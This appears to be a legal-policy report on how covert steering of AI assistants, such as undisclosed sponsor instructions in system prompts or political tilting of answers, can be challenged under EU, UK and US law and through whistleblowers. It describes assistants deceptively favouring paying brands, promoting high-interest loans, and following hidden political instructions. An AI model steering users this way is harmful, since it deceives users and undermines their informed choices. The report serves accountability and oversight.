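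## Complaints, collective claims and audits in Europe

People in the European Union can complain about covert steering without showing that it harmed them. A ChatGPT user can go to a regulator in her own country, anyone can report a suspected breach of the EU's AI Act, and consumer organisations can sue on behalf of large groups. But a regulator usually only has to consider the complaint. The best European rule against paid steering is an older ban on undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. Political steering is harder to challenge, and much depends on duties that ChatGPT does not have to meet until January 2027.

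### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and puts extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category that previously included only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it converses with users and searches the web. OpenAI has four months to comply, so the extra duties do not yet apply in early December 2026.

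ChatGPT passed the threshold long ago. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that its search features had 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025. The designation was based on a figure of 159.1 million, according to PPC Land (2026), and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. OpenAI calculates these numbers itself, but it would have to be overstating the latest one by a factor of four for the true number to fall below the threshold.

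All three figures count only people who use ChatGPT to search, which has started a dispute over whether the designation also covers ordinary chat. According to Stan's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026), the DSA should now apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not when she discusses whom to vote for. MLex reported that Members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two. The Commission's decision might contain the answer, but it was still unpublished on 3 September, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026).

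The wording of the DSA favours the narrow view. It defines a search engine as a service that lets users "perform searches of, in principle, all websites" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*), and a model that answers from its training alone does not search any websites. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini says that the DSA applies to intermediaries, which pass on other people's content, whereas a chatbot generates most of its own.

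Lorente and Gardhouse argue for covering both. They say that a model is trained on much of the web and retrieves facts from its parameters somewhat as a search engine retrieves pages from an index. ChatGPT also searches automatically, for about 46 per cent of prompts, so on the narrow view a user's protection could depend on whether the software ran a search. That seems a good reason to change the law, but the comparison with an index relies on a very broad reading of the present definition.

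Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest a more modest route. OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and from "related systems", and chat could be one of those. The Commission says it can investigate any related system. This might cover most steering, because the same model writes the answers with or without a search. If OpenAI had trained it to prefer brand A, an investigator examining the search answers would have good reason to examine the training too. An instruction that worked only when the assistant did not search would be harder to bring into such an investigation.

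OpenAI could challenge the designation in court. Amazon and Zalando challenged theirs, and the EU's General Court rejected both cases in 2025, though neither concerned a chatbot.

The August decision did not affect Claude or the separate Gemini app. The DSA partly covers Grok because X, which offers it, is a very large platform. MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026) describes tests by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe during that year's Hungarian election, in which ChatGPT and Gemini often gave "unreliable" and "inconsistent" guidance. The group wants the same rules to apply to both chatbots.

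### What the new duties could reveal

OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's "systemic risks" every year, and again before it launches any feature likely to affect those risks critically. Under the DSA, these include harm to elections, civic discourse and fundamental rights, including media pluralism and consumer protection. An instruction to hide criticism of a politician would clearly belong in the assessment. Secret payments from brands probably would too, as a threat to consumer protection. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI to have to account for its advertising system.

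OpenAI writes the assessment itself, which weakens the duty. OpenAI may well report an unintended political lean that it has measured, but a company that hides a sponsor from its users is unlikely to list the arrangement as a risk. The duty still has some value in that case, because leaving out a known practice would itself break the DSA, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue.

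An outside firm must then audit OpenAI's compliance every year, with access to its data and premises. An auditor who read the logs could find an instruction that no user had ever seen. But the auditor checks whether OpenAI met its duties under the DSA, not whether each answer was honest. OpenAI also chooses and pays the firm, which raises doubts about the firm's independence. An auditor who samples a few weeks of system prompts could easily miss a line in force for four days in March.

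The final text of the DSA, published by the Council of the EU, requires a provider to release its risk assessment and audit report within three months of receiving the audit. The first audit is due within a year of the duties starting, so OpenAI may publish nothing until about April 2028. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but it must send the full reports to the Commission and the Irish regulator and explain what it removed. If an auditor found a contract for paid recommendations, ChatGPT's users might therefore not learn of it, even though the Commission would.

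The public archive of advertisements should be useful sooner. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation, according to Slaughter and May (2026). The archive must record each advertisement, the advertiser, the dates it ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. It must keep each entry for a year after the advertisement last ran. Outside testers could use the dates to compare ChatGPT's recommendations before and after a brand starts advertising.

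The archive will contain only what OpenAI treats as advertising, so it would not include secret fees for recommendations or a preference for OpenAI's own products or its management's politics.

It is less clear which of the DSA's other advertising rules apply. PPC Land lists the requirement to tell users, next to each advertisement, who paid for it. But that requirement applies to online platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine. If a very large search engine uses a recommender system, it must also offer at least one version that does not profile the user. Bassini doubts whether a chatbot has a recommender system. If it does, the rule would let testers compare ordinary answers with unprofiled ones and look for steering aimed at particular kinds of people.

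### Researchers' access to data

The fourth duty could provide the best evidence. Vetted researchers can request a provider's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what they can request, including advertising prices, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, which show different versions of a service to different users. A university could therefore request the results of any experiments OpenAI has run on its advertisements. Commercial objections do not automatically block a request, but they may lead to stricter conditions, such as access only through a secure system.

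The list of examples does not mention system prompts or training data, but it is not exhaustive. The larger problem is eligibility, because vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. This excludes a vacuum-cleaner maker demoted in an assistant's answers. Researchers must also justify the request as a study of systemic risk. A study of paid influence across a whole market would probably qualify, but a study of one brand's suspicious run of recommendations might not. The regulator in the country where the provider is established decides on the request. For ChatGPT, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

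Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is "publicly accessible" on the service. That covers millions of posts on a social network but may cover very little on ChatGPT, where an answer normally exists only in one user's conversation. Researchers could argue that ChatGPT's answers are publicly accessible because anyone can get one by asking, and that the right should therefore let them send thousands of automated questions despite OpenAI's terms of service. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have decided this.

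Enforcement of these rights has so far concerned social networks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for a poor advertising archive and partly for obstructing researchers. X's terms barred researchers from collecting even public data by automated means, so the decision slightly supports the argument about automated questions. In October 2025 the Commission had reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok also made public data too hard to access.

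Researchers can also go to court. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International public data for a study of the German election. The court lifted the order in May, long after the election, because it did not think the matter urgent enough for an emergency ruling.

Vetted access to internal data began only in late October 2025, so there is little record of its use. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of the year, and PPC Land reports that the applicants withdrew six of them. The most relevant project is at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, it is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites.

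The Commission has also been investigating Grok and X's recommender systems since January 2026, though the case began over sexualised images rather than steered answers. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) puts the typical length of a DSA investigation at 18 to 24 months, which is still much shorter than the Google Shopping case.

Verfassungsblog also points out that the Commission, a political body, is the sole enforcer of the extra duties, and that the United States has imposed visa bans on people involved in European technology regulation. An American provider with political support in Washington may therefore be able to resist enforcement through political pressure as well as legal arguments.

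### Who may complain, and to whom

Under the DSA, any user of a service can complain about a suspected breach to the regulator in her own country, even if she has not lost money. The regulator must assess the complaint and, where appropriate, pass it to the regulator in the country where the provider is established. The user can also have a nonprofit organisation complain for her, and she has a right to be heard and to be kept informed about her complaint.

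This standing is modest, because the regulator can assess the complaint and then do nothing. Germany's regulator acted on 1.3 per cent of the complaints it received in its first year, PPC Land reports. Many of the others may have been hopeless or sent to the wrong place, but the figure suggests that a complaint is unlikely to lead to an investigation. A complaint that OpenAI had neglected a systemic risk would also have to reach the European Commission, because national regulators do not enforce the extra duties for very large services.

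A user can seek compensation for a loss caused by a breach of the DSA. She must show that OpenAI broke a duty, such as the duty to reduce a risk it had identified. Like an American plaintiff, she then has difficulty proving that the breach caused her loss.

Article 85 of the AI Act is broader. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the authority that supervises compliance, whether or not they use the assistant. An independent evaluator or a rival company could submit its test results. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

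Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act's remaining provisions took effect. The amendments that Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026, as part of the digital omnibus package, left that date unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, in most cases until December 2027. These systems include AI intended to influence elections or how people vote, so duties that might have covered some political steering will take effect more than a year late.

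The amendments also give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in supervising assistants whose provider built the underlying model, and AI inside very large platforms and search engines. A complaint about ChatGPT would therefore probably reach the Commission under either law. This should reduce the risk that 27 national authorities each leave the matter to another, but it leaves a complainant with fewer alternatives if the Commission does not take up the complaint.

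The DSA and the AI Act also differ in what they examine. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the legal scholar Natali Helberger explains that the DSA can widen an investigation from the risks of the model itself to how people use it. The AI Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks, and the code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 lists harmful manipulation as one of them. But providers report these assessments mainly to the AI Office. The Act also requires providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but this doesn't help someone who already knows that and wants to know who paid for the answer.

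### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative uses of AI outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban could cover covert steering, but only if an authority establishes several things, the last of which is hard to prove.

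| What the authority must establish | A vacuum cleaner that costs €40 more | A tilted answer about a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes, if the assistant conceals the sponsor and plays down cheaper models | Yes, if it follows a hidden instruction; doubtful for an unplanned lean |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Yes, since this is what the sponsor pays for | Probably, if the aim was to win votes |
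| An appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision | Probably | Arguable, since voters have many other sources |
| A decision that people would not otherwise have made | Possible to show for a group, rarely for one buyer | Very hard to show |
| Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely | No for one buyer; arguable for a great many | Doubtful |

The wording is more helpful on causation than American law because it refers to "a person or a group of persons". An authority could rely on a group result like that of the bookshop experiment without identifying which people the steering swayed. The authority also does not have to prove that the provider intended harm.

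The requirement of significant harm is the main obstacle. A shopper who loses €40 on a vacuum cleaner has not been significantly harmed. The article also covers harm to a group, so an authority could try adding the losses together. The concealed persuasion in the experiment would divert at least 139,000 of a million shoppers, who would lose about €5.6 million in total at €40 each. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the scale, severity and duration of the harm are all relevant. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a judge may well decide that the ban does not cover small individual losses, even a very large number of them.

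Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. This can also protect labelled advertisements, but probably not secret payments, because they break consumer law.

The ban applies more clearly when the purchase can ruin someone financially. Most models in Wu and colleagues' payday-lender test promoted a high-interest loan, which could easily do significant harm to a user in financial trouble. The next provision of Article 5 separately bans AI that exploits a person's social or economic situation.

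It is hard to say what harm a slanted political answer does. The preamble mentions health and financial interests in particular, and a voter who changes her mind has suffered harm to neither. An authority could argue that the steering harmed the electorate as a group, but it would then have to explain why an unfair newspaper does not do the same. It would have a much better case if the assistant caused people to miss the vote by giving them the wrong polling date. Otherwise the DSA seems more suitable, because it lists elections among the risks and does not require proof that anyone voted differently.

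Paid political steering may also break a separate EU regulation, which since October 2025 has required publishers to label political advertising and identify its sponsor. The regulation would probably apply if a party secretly bought favourable answers. It is less clear whether it would apply to an owner who tilted the answers out of conviction, without backing from a campaign.

### Hidden advertising and paid ranking

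The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law from 2005, covers the vacuum cleaner example better than the AI Act does. Its blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances includes providing search results without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement, or any payment made specifically for a higher ranking. The EU added this entry in a 2019 reform that took effect in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released.

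If brand A pays for first place in an assistant's recommendations and the assistant doesn't disclose it, that alone should be enough to establish a breach. Nobody has to show significant harm, a false statement about the product, or a customer who would have chosen differently. The preamble to the 2019 reform also counts indirect payment, such as a higher commission per sale in return for a better position, so it covers the commissions that OpenAI's promise about "ads" may leave out.

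A provider's best defence would be that a conversational answer is not a search result. That is hard to argue for an answer based on a web search, especially now that the Commission has called ChatGPT a search engine. It is more plausible when the model recommends a product without searching the web. A complainant could then turn to another blacklist entry, on paid promotion disguised as editorial content in the media. The EU's Court of Justice read this entry broadly in *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021), where a clothing retailer had let a magazine use its photographs free of charge. The court held that payment need not be in money. It is unclear whether an assistant counts as "media".

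If neither entry applies, the complainant can rely on the directive's general rule against hiding the commercial purpose of a practice, but must then show that the concealment was likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy. The bookshop experiment would offer only limited support, because labels and warnings made little difference to what people chose in it.

The blacklist entries still require proof of payment, which outsiders rarely have. But the directive requires member states to let their courts order a trader to prove the accuracy of its factual claims, where appropriate. A European judge could therefore order OpenAI to produce evidence that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, before the complainant had seen any internal documents. This power does not help against a provider that makes no such claim.

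When a provider promotes its own products, there may be no payment to disclose, so a complainant would have to rely on the general rule. The directive doesn't cover most political steering, because it applies only to practices connected with selling something to consumers. But the assistant is itself a product, so a provider that sold subscriptions with a precise and false promise of political neutrality could be misleading its customers.

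### Consumer organisations in court

The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets consumer organisations sue over breaches of listed EU laws, including the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the DSA and, since August 2026, the AI Act. Each member state decides which organisations qualify. To bring cases in other member states, an organisation must be a nonprofit and independent of businesses with an interest in the case, so a brand could not set one up to sue a competitor.

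The organisation can ask for an order to stop the practice, for redress such as refunds, or both. To get an order to stop, it only has to show that the practice breaks one of the listed laws and harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. It does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the provider acted on purpose or carelessly. This removes most of the difficulties that make users' claims fail in American courts.

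The organisation can also get evidence from the provider. Once it has presented the evidence reasonably available to it and indicated what else the provider holds, the court can order disclosure under national rules. A paired test that shows a strong preference for brand A, together with archive entries showing that brand A started advertising in the same week, would be a sensible basis for such a request. But national rules differ a good deal, and judges in many European countries are used to ordering much less disclosure than American judges.

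Redress is harder to obtain because the directive leaves proof of individual loss largely to national law, and it may be impossible to identify the buyers whom the steering swayed. As in America, a claim for part of the subscription price would avoid the need to identify them. In some countries consumers must join a claim to benefit from it, and those who live outside the country where the claim is brought must always do so. People who do not know that an assistant steered them are unlikely to join.

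Legal costs also limit claims for redress. An organisation that loses one normally has to pay the provider's costs, and few consumer groups could risk that with only a statistical test as evidence. They are more likely to wait for a regulator's decision or a leaked document before suing, since they can use a final ruling by a court or authority as evidence. Without either, they would risk less money by applying for an order to stop the steering.

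### Britain

Britain is outside these EU arrangements, but since April 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide, without going to court first, that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits disguised paid promotion and hiding commercial intent, so a secretly sponsored recommendation would be an obvious target. The CMA can demand internal documents to find out whether there was a sponsor.

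Individuals can report a practice to the CMA but cannot make it investigate. Some consumer bodies, including Which? and Citizens Advice, can bring a "super-complaint" about a feature of a market that significantly harms consumers, and the CMA must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. The CMA may decide to do nothing, but the AI Act does not guarantee anyone even a reasoned response. A super-complaint would suit hidden sponsorship across several assistants better than one odd result from one of them.

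The CMA can also use competition law. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct. The decision covers AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode but left out the Gemini assistant for the time being. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, which could limit hidden favouritism in AI summaries even if no consumer had complained. ChatGPT has no such status, so for now a British complaint about its answers would have to rest mainly on consumer law.

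## Insiders who report steering

Employees and contractors are often the only people who know both that a provider changed its assistant's answers and why. In most cases, American law protects them from retaliation only if they reasonably believe the provider broke a law. An engineer who reports a secret payment from a brand is therefore much safer than one who reports a political instruction from the owner. European Union law protects more people, sometimes even when they go to the press.

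### What insiders can prove

Someone who adds brand A to a system prompt knows, without running 194 trials, that the assistant favours brand A. Her employer's software probably records each change to the prompt, with its date, author and approver. If the line about brand A appeared two days after the sales department signed a contract with the brand, the record and the contract together would be close to proof of paid steering.

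When a provider steers through training, the best evidence may be the written instructions for the people who rate answers or write examples. A guideline to mark down answers critical of a sponsor would establish intent, which outside testing could not. People who trained Grok spoke to Business Insider, which in February 2025 described guidelines that told them to look out for "woke ideology".

Few insiders see the whole arrangement. A rater may know only the guideline, and a salesperson may know the contract but not whether anyone carried it out. The engineer may have only the line that steers the answers and a message saying that the partnerships team wanted it. Even so, an authority can use a tip that proves little to work out which week's records to demand, and can then find the rest.

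### Protection in American law

Whistleblower laws usually let an employee sue if her employer dismisses or otherwise punishes her for reporting steering, but someone else normally has to challenge the steering itself. The table compares the main laws, with "SEC" standing for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

| Law | Would it cover a report of steering? | Who can receive the report | Reward |
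|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes the steering is illegal | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | None |
| California's SB 53 | Hardly ever | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, certain colleagues | None |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | If it appears to involve fraud or break an SEC rule | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | None |
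| Dodd-Frank Act | If it appears to break securities law | The SEC | 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, if penalties exceed $1 million |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | If it appears to break federal law | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | None |

California's general statute is the most useful for staff at the many providers based there. It applies to every industry and to breaches of state as well as federal law, so it would cover a report of a false promise about advertising. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if her belief was reasonable. If her employer punishes her within 90 days of the report, it has to rebut a presumption of retaliation, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from two nonprofits.

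*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, points out that the statute protects employees but not contractors. This gap is large because providers often use contractors to test models, and they may see instructions that no customer will. The penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, although an employee can also sue for damages.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful models, adds very little protection for someone reporting steering. It protects staff who manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping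 its developer's control. Steering that cost users $2 billion through millions of small purchases would not qualify.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group of employees whom SB 53 protects. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary, traces the whistleblower provisions in AI laws to the founding stories of the major labs, whose staff have long seen their work as potentially catastrophic. This may explain the focus on catastrophe. The drafters don't seem to have been thinking of hidden advertising, a more ordinary kind of misconduct.

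Under the text of SB 53 published by FindLaw, a developer may not make its safety employees sign a contract that prevents reports protected by the general whistleblower statute. A member of the safety team could therefore report false advertising to the attorney general despite a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 also requires an anonymous internal channel, but this is less useful because companies only have to accept reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 itself.

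Securities law has mattered more since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, joining Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, on the stock market. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules. It also protects those who report suspected wire fraud, the use of electronic communications to cheat people out of money or property. A federal appeals court in Denver decided in 2013 that the reported fraud need not concern shareholders. If a provider sold subscriptions by promising independent answers while secretly selling those answers to sponsors, an employee could reasonably suspect wire fraud. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the Act to employees of a listed company's contractors, so it may protect some people whom California's statute leaves out.

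The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers rewards only for information about breaches of securities law. If a company were penalised $50 million for hiding a sponsorship deal from investors, the person who reported it could receive $5 million to $15 million. If she reported it to the Federal Trade Commission as a deception of users, she would receive nothing, because the FTC has no such programme. Insiders therefore have a strong financial reason to present harm to users as harm to shareholders.

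In unusual cases an insider can sue over the steering itself. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. If a federal agency bought an assistant under a contract that banned hidden sponsorship, an engineer who knew of a sponsor could sue on the government's behalf, but not on behalf of ordinary subscribers.

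### The proposed federal law

No federal law gives general protection to private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would partly fill this gap for AI. It would cover reports of any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. A report that a provider had broken its promise about advertising would qualify, because breaking the promise would probably violate the FTC Act. The bill would not cover a report of a breach of state law alone.

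The bill also protects reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Secret steering on behalf of a foreign government might meet that test, but a hidden preference for one brand of vacuum cleaner wouldn't. Gitau and colleagues object that the wording about an appropriate response would let an employer defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

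Unlike California's statute, the bill would protect independent contractors and former staff. A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would be entitled to her job back and twice her lost pay.

The bill would leave some likely witnesses exposed. It does not clearly protect an outside evaluator's staff from retaliation by the AI company, because they don't work for that company. It also excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, and gives word processors and map software as examples. A company could argue that this exclusion covers an assistant built into an office program, even though a sponsor might pay well to influence one.

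The bill is still not law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Nothing indicates that the amendment had been enacted by early December.

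If the bill does not pass, it will lapse with this Congress in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports hopes for more attention to consumer protection once Democrats take the majority that month. A draft Senate bill, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), could weaken existing protection by overriding state AI laws. It might displace SB 53, but probably not California's general statute, which is not about AI.

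### The European directive

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group: employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and suppliers' staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It covers reports of breaches of a long list of EU laws, including the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A rater in Dublin who learned that brand A was secretly paying for a higher ranking would have a clear law to cite. The AI Act has been on the list since 2 August 2026, so reports of manipulation that the Act prohibits also qualify.

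The insider must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns one of the listed laws. The directive covers unlawful conduct and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. Covering the second kind would help her if brand A disguised its payment as a consultancy fee to stay just within the wording of the ban.

An insider can report to her employer or go straight to an authority, which normally has to respond within three months, or six in justified cases. If her employer then treats her badly, it has to prove that it had a reason other than her report. The directive does not require member states to offer rewards.

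The European Commission's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's provider can use it to send encrypted, anonymous reports and exchange messages with officials. The AI Office enforces the AI Act, but the clearest European rule against secret payment is in consumer law, which national authorities enforce. An insider who knows about a hidden sponsor should probably contact a national consumer authority as well. The Commission also has a separate channel for breaches of the Digital Services Act, which would suit a report that ChatGPT's yearly risk assessment omitted a known practice.

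An engineer in San Francisco can use these channels if the steering affects Europeans. But the directive works through the national laws of member states, so it probably wouldn't stop her employer from dismissing her in California.

### When the steering may be legal

Most of this protection depends on the employee's reasonable belief that the company broke a law. California's courts do not expect her to prove a violation, but in *Love v. Motion Industries* (2004), a federal judge in California said that she must be able to point to some statute, rule or regulation that the conduct may have violated.

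An engineer who sees a sponsor's name in the prompt of an assistant that promises independent answers can easily find a law that forbids it. This is harder if the company has promised nothing and the prompt promotes its own products. If the prompt protects a politician whom the owner admires, she may not find any law that clearly forbids it. Lawyers disagree about whether political steering is deception, and the engineer has to make her own judgment before she knows who is right.

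The FTC's draft policy on the "suppression of accuracy" may help an engineer who reports steering, despite its legal weaknesses. If the main federal consumer agency has said that secret ideological steering is probably illegal, it is hard to call her unreasonable for believing the same. Her employer would reply that the policy was only a proposal and that many lawyers thought it unconstitutional. She might win that argument, but she would be risking her job by relying on it.

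Laws that protect people who report dangers, even when no law has been broken, would rarely help either. New York's statute covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. It might cover a report that an assistant steered patients towards a sponsor's unsuitable drug, but probably not a report that it steered voters.

A better approach would follow SB 53, which bans developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that this lets any employee report such a statement as a violation of law. A similar ban on false statements about who influences an assistant's answers would give insiders an equally definite violation to report.

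### Confidentiality agreements

An employee with a good legal claim may still believe she signed it away. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although nearly $2 million was at stake. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

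In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, alleging that some required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to a reward. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. The same month Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had required people not to criticise the company and to keep that requirement secret. He said Anthropic was dropping these terms and would not hold former staff to them.

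A promise like this usually can't stop an insider from reporting a crime to the authorities, but she may not know that. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) describes such agreements as having a "chilling effect" on reports to the government. An SEC rule makes it illegal to impede, or try to impede, someone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, and it applies to private companies too. Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, because the bill in Congress would void such an agreement only for someone who reports despite it.

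Fear of losing money or immigration status can also keep people quiet. Anthropic's engineers earn a median of about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and 44 to 57 per cent of that (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) is equity. American courts have not settled whether a dismissed whistleblower can recover equity that she had not yet fully earned. Many AI workers hold visas that depend on their employer, so a dismissal could force them to leave the country.

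### An engineer's choices

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco reviews changes to an assistant's system prompt. One new line instructs the assistant to recommend bookkeeping software from a company that owns 8 per cent of her employer, and not to mention the connection. Her employer is publicly traded and says on its website that commercial relationships never affect the assistant's answers.

She could begin with her manager or the legal department, which is the fastest way to get the line removed. There may also be an innocent explanation, such as a test that never reached the public. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a report is protected even if the person who receives it already knows about the violation, so she could safely report to her manager even if her manager wrote the line. Her report should be in writing and include the date, the exact instruction, and the law she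 thinks the company is breaking. A dated report would also help if the company later blamed her, as xAI blamed individual employees for changes to Grok.

An internal report may achieve nothing. OpenAI staff warned executives that the company was supervising its model tests poorly, but the executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases, according to a September 2026 New York Times report summarised in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An internal report also identifies the engineer who makes it and alerts anyone who might want to delete messages.

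California law lets her go directly to the state's attorney general or the FTC instead. Both can demand the prompt history, the investor's emails and any contract. She could also report to the SEC. Listed companies must disclose dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a shareholder with more than 5 per cent has a material interest, and an undisclosed favour to this investor might break that rule. The SEC accepts anonymous reports, and she could still claim a reward if she reported through a lawyer.

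Taking documents is riskier than describing them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets her reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected violation of law. This much more clearly covers the one page containing the instruction than a download of the whole prompt archive, most of which is unrelated to the investor.

None of the American laws in the table protects her if she sends the line to a journalist. Her employer could dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The journalist could keep her name secret, but perhaps only four people saw the change before it went live, so her employer might still identify her. The EU directive would protect a colleague in Dublin who went to the press after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action in time. He could go straight to the press if there were a manifest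 danger to the public interest, or if the authority seemed likely to be colluding with the company.

Publicity has often worked faster than the authorities. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' shares after newspapers and websites reported it, and xAI removed the instruction protecting Musk and Trump after users posted it. The engineer may reasonably conclude that going to the press is her most effective option and also the one most likely to end her career.

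If the line instead told the assistant to play down criticism of the investor's political allies, and the company had never promised neutrality, her position would be much worse. An internal report or a complaint to the attorney general might not be protected, because she could not easily name a law the company had broken.

### Trade secrets, mistakes and ordinary product decisions

Companies reasonably worry about these reports because a system prompt can contain months of work that a competitor would like to copy, and a leak may also show attackers how to get around safety measures. These are good arguments against giving a whole prompt to a newspaper but weak ones against giving one line to an official who has to keep it confidential. The 2016 Act already makes that distinction.

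Employees can also be mistaken, because most of them see only part of a decision. Out of context, the patch that had Claude treat Trump as president might look like political steering instead of a correction for old training data. A line recommending an investor's bookkeeping software might exist because the assistant can't operate any other. An investigator who can read the emails and compare the alternatives is much more likely to find such explanations than readers of a leaked screenshot. Protecting confidential reports should therefore reduce false scandals, if people trust the authority to act on them.

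A few people will report out of malice or for money. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and paid rewards to 47 people. Sorting through so many tips takes work, but the SEC pays only when information leads to a successful case, so a false accusation earns nothing. EU countries must also penalise people who knowingly make false reports. An employee with a grudge may still be telling the truth, and the EU directive's preamble treats her motives as irrelevant. That seems right for steering, since the prompt history will show whether the line she reported exists.

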